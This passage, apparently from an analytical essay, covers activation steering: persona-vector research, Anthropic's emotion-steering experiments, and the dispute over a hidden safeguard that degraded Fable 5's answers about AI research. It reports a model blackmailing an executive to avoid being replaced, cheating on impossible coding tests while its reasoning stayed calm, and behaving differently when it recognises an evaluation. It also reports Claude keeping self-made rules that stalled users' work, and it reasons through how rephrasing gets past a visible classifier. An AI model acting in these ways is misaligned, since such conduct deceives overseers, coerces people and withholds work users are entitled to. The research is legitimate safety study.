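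This risk may have helped to end one or both previews, but that is only an inference. It probably matters more to Anthropic than it did to Goodfire, which used models that anyone could already download and alter. Goodfire also considered those models too weak to add much to the most serious dangers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and keeps its weights private. Letting customers change Claude's activations would give some of them a way around that training. Anthropic can avoid this by choosing the features and strengths itself and testing them before customers use the model.

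## Steering as a control held by the developer

Anthropic controlled the steering in Golden Gate Claude, and the previews that followed let customers control it. Researchers can also steer a copy of a model to learn how it works or how it would behave in a particular situation. A developer can also steer the model its customers are using, for its own reasons.

Golden Gate Claude looks most like this last arrangement, in which the developer controls the steering. Its announcement also suggested this, because the future uses it mentioned were in safety, and a company is unlikely to let customers control safety measures. By late 2026, researchers routinely steered models, and Anthropic had listed steering among the ways it might secretly limit a model sold to the public.

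### Steering a model to study it

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a way to find "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The procedure starts with a written description of the trait. A language model uses this to write pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its absence, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another model checks which answers show the trait. The researchers then apply the older averaging method to the two groups of answers, which doesn't require a dictionary of features. When they added a multiple of the resulting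 vector to the activations, the model showed more of the trait.

They also used the vectors to track how training changes a model. They fine-tuned models on flawed data and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated with how strongly the trait appeared afterwards, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97 depending on the trait and model.

The researchers' most surprising experiment added the vector for an unwanted trait during training. Suppose some bad training conversations would teach a model to shift its activations 4 units in the evil direction (an invented figure). If the researchers add those 4 units, the model already fits the conversations better, and training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce the shift. They then remove the vector, so the finished model runs without steering. This limited the unwanted traits with little loss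 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, whereas subtracting the vector from a model after training tended to lower its accuracy.

Anthropic's interpretability team used a similar method in April 2026 to study emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. The team ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This produced a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

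The researchers tried these directions in a staged test. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it towards desperation raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it towards calm lowered it to zero. The test was designed to show whether the model's representations of emotions influence its behaviour, and these results are good evidence that they can. The researchers did not claim that the model feels anything.

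In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass. Steering it towards desperation made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Steering therefore isn't always visible in what a model writes, though Golden Gate Claude could give the impression that it is.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document reporting the developer's tests of its new models, describes more uses of this kind. Anthropic's researchers steered Mythos 5 against "grader awareness", its internal representation that something is grading its work, and found that this affected how it communicated in coding tasks. They also suppressed its representations of being under evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will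 behave elsewhere, and suppressing the recognition is one way to check for this.

Researchers can tolerate faults in these experiments that would ruin a product, because they can discard runs that produce nonsense and no customer receives the steered copy. Off-target effects are still a problem. If suppressing a model's awareness of a test also made it careless, researchers could mistake the carelessness for the model's natural behaviour.

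### The safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Classifiers in Fable 5 screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggered a classifier went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

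The card described different safeguards for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, including requests about building software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original the day after the release. In it, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

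The phrase "such as" leaves it unclear which methods Anthropic used. In the revised card, Anthropic says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". So steering vectors may have altered customers' answers that week, but no public document proves it.

A steering vector would suit this safeguard. Golden Gate Claude's clamp was on for every token of every conversation, but software could add a vector only when a classifier flags a request. If traffic means requests, the safeguard would alter about three in every ten thousand (0.03 per cent). The share could be much higher for the affected organisations. If they made up 0.1 per cent of all organisations and every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the safeguard would alter up to 30 per cent of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower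 the figure.

Making a model worse at one kind of work also proved difficult. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and "apparent distress" in instances of Mythos 5. Anthropic began tracking signs of distress through the model's behaviour and probes of its activations, and found no increase in the version it launched. It also interviewed Claude models about the plan. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. This evidence does not establish that the model suffered, but some people had similar concerns about Golden Gate Claude after watching it struggle to stop talking about the bridge.

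### Two days in June

The policy drew harsh criticism. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile", both quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the open-source startup Prime Intellect says it felt as if Anthropic were telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

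Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. It told WIRED "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From then on, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about cybersecurity did. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason by default, but could choose to have Opus answer instead. Anthropic revised the card on 11 June.

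Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the model's documentation had not disclosed the restriction; the documentation disclosed it on page 13. But Anthropic hid each use of the policy, so customers could know that the company altered some answers without being able to tell whether it had altered theirs.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison would have preferred it to drop both.

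### The argument over hiding it

In the card, Anthropic says it restricted this kind of help because it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It also notes that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* adds that Anthropic had a national security reason, to stop "foreign adversaries" from getting ahead of the United States in chips and language models.

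In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motive was partly competitive, but he thought hiding the refusal was a serious mistake. This distinction seems right, because a company can decline a job without pretending to do it.

Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard were mainly practical. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it. Building one takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives.

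Telling users when a request has been blocked does help them probe the classifier. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the ways to phrase a forbidden request. Someone who sees a notice after every block can keep rephrasing, and will need ten attempts on average to get through (1 ÷ 0.1) if the attempts are independent. Without the notice, they have ten answers and must work out which one is good. A well-equipped AI laboratory could do that by running the code and measuring the results, but a student with one graphics card and little time would find it much harder. So secrecy probably gave less protection against the rivals Anthropic worried about most than against people who posed little danger.

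The visible safeguards did produce silly mistakes. When Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", they downgraded him to Opus. But he knew about the downgrade and could complain, and the same question worked normally a day later. Anthropic also got better at avoiding such mistakes with practice. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released that November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. Those figures cover cybersecurity and biology and come from Anthropic, but they make its June argument look like an argument for releasing the model later.

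The critics' best argument is about trust. Davis (2026), in *"Trust Us" Is Not a Control Surface*, writes as a customer who runs a small mortgage company. He argues that once a vendor admits to secretly degrading some answers, "every single output becomes suspect", because customers can't see where the forbidden category begins.

Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose a request to Fable 5 produces broken code 20 per cent of the time normally and 60 per cent of the time under the safeguard (both figures invented). A failure then triples the odds that the safeguard interfered. For a customer whose chance of interference started at Anthropic's average of 0.03 per cent, it rises to about 0.09 per cent, and the broken code is almost certainly an ordinary mistake. But for an engineer building a pretraining pipeline, the chance might start at 30 per cent and rise to about 56 per cent, so that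 engineer can't tell whether the failure came from an ordinary mistake or the safeguard.

The mortgage lender's reassurance also depends on the 0.03 per cent figure, which is Anthropic's estimate and which no customer can check. His chance of interference stays small only while Anthropic keeps the category narrow. Davis concludes that people should use open models, which they can inspect and run themselves. Running the model themselves would stop a vendor from secretly steering it at runtime, but whoever trained it could still have weakened it beforehand.

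A hidden downgrade can also lead customers to spend days and a good deal of money acting on a subtly worse answer, whereas after a refusal they can use another model. Academic researchers who test models complained that they might publish scores for a weakened Fable 5 without knowing it. Lambert did not object to the visible filters in this way. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls them frustrating but within Anthropic's power and consistent with its views.

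On balance, the critics were right about the secrecy. Anthropic may have been right that unrestricted help with frontier development was dangerous, but within two days it found that it could restrict that help openly. A hidden safeguard would be easier to defend if a visible one could not work, if a single success could cause catastrophic harm, and if outsiders could audit how often the safeguard was used and on whom. Anthropic did not claim that a visible safeguard could not work, and it described no outside audit.

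### The bridge and the hidden vector

People who used Golden Gate Claude knew which concept Anthropic had amplified, and they could go back to the ordinary model if they disliked the steered one. Most of the fun came from seeing the change. The Fable 5 safeguard, by contrast, would have worked only if users did not see it.

The method may have been the same in both cases, but the demonstration is a poor guide to how developers might use steering because it taught people to expect an obsession. At least one observer later blamed steering for Grok's obsession. A model that has become slightly worse at distributed training shows no obsession for people to notice. Two months before Fable 5, Anthropic's experiments on desperation showed that steering can change what a model does without changing its tone.

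At the end of November 2026, after Anthropic had ended its policy of degrading Claude's answers about AI research, several users accused the company of training Claude to sabotage their work. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, describes the complaints and the reply from Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also had a contract with the company, said Claude would try to spoil AI research at every stage. Arbus denied that Anthropic was degrading answers about AI research while running the model, but admitted that it had done so for the first two days after Fable 5's release and called that a mistake.

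The evidence for sabotage was thin. Some of it was Claude apologising when users confronted it, but Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they have made the right choice. Arbus blamed excessive caution and said that in long tasks Claude kept following rules it had made up. He said the same thing happened with Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work. Breunig still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI. The two days in June probably added to the distrust, because Anthropic was now denying something it had once announced as a policy.

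Arbus also confirmed that Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research. He said the limit affected only what the model could do and did not quietly spoil anyone's work. It appears to come from training, because he contrasted Fable 5.2 with models that had not had the same training changes. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version Anthropic gave to METR, a testing organisation, was stronger at AI research than the released version.

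A limit built in by training applies equally to every customer and doesn't depend on a classifier's prediction of a user's intent. It is also harder to examine, because engineers can't switch it off and compare the model's answers with and without it, as they can with a steering vector.
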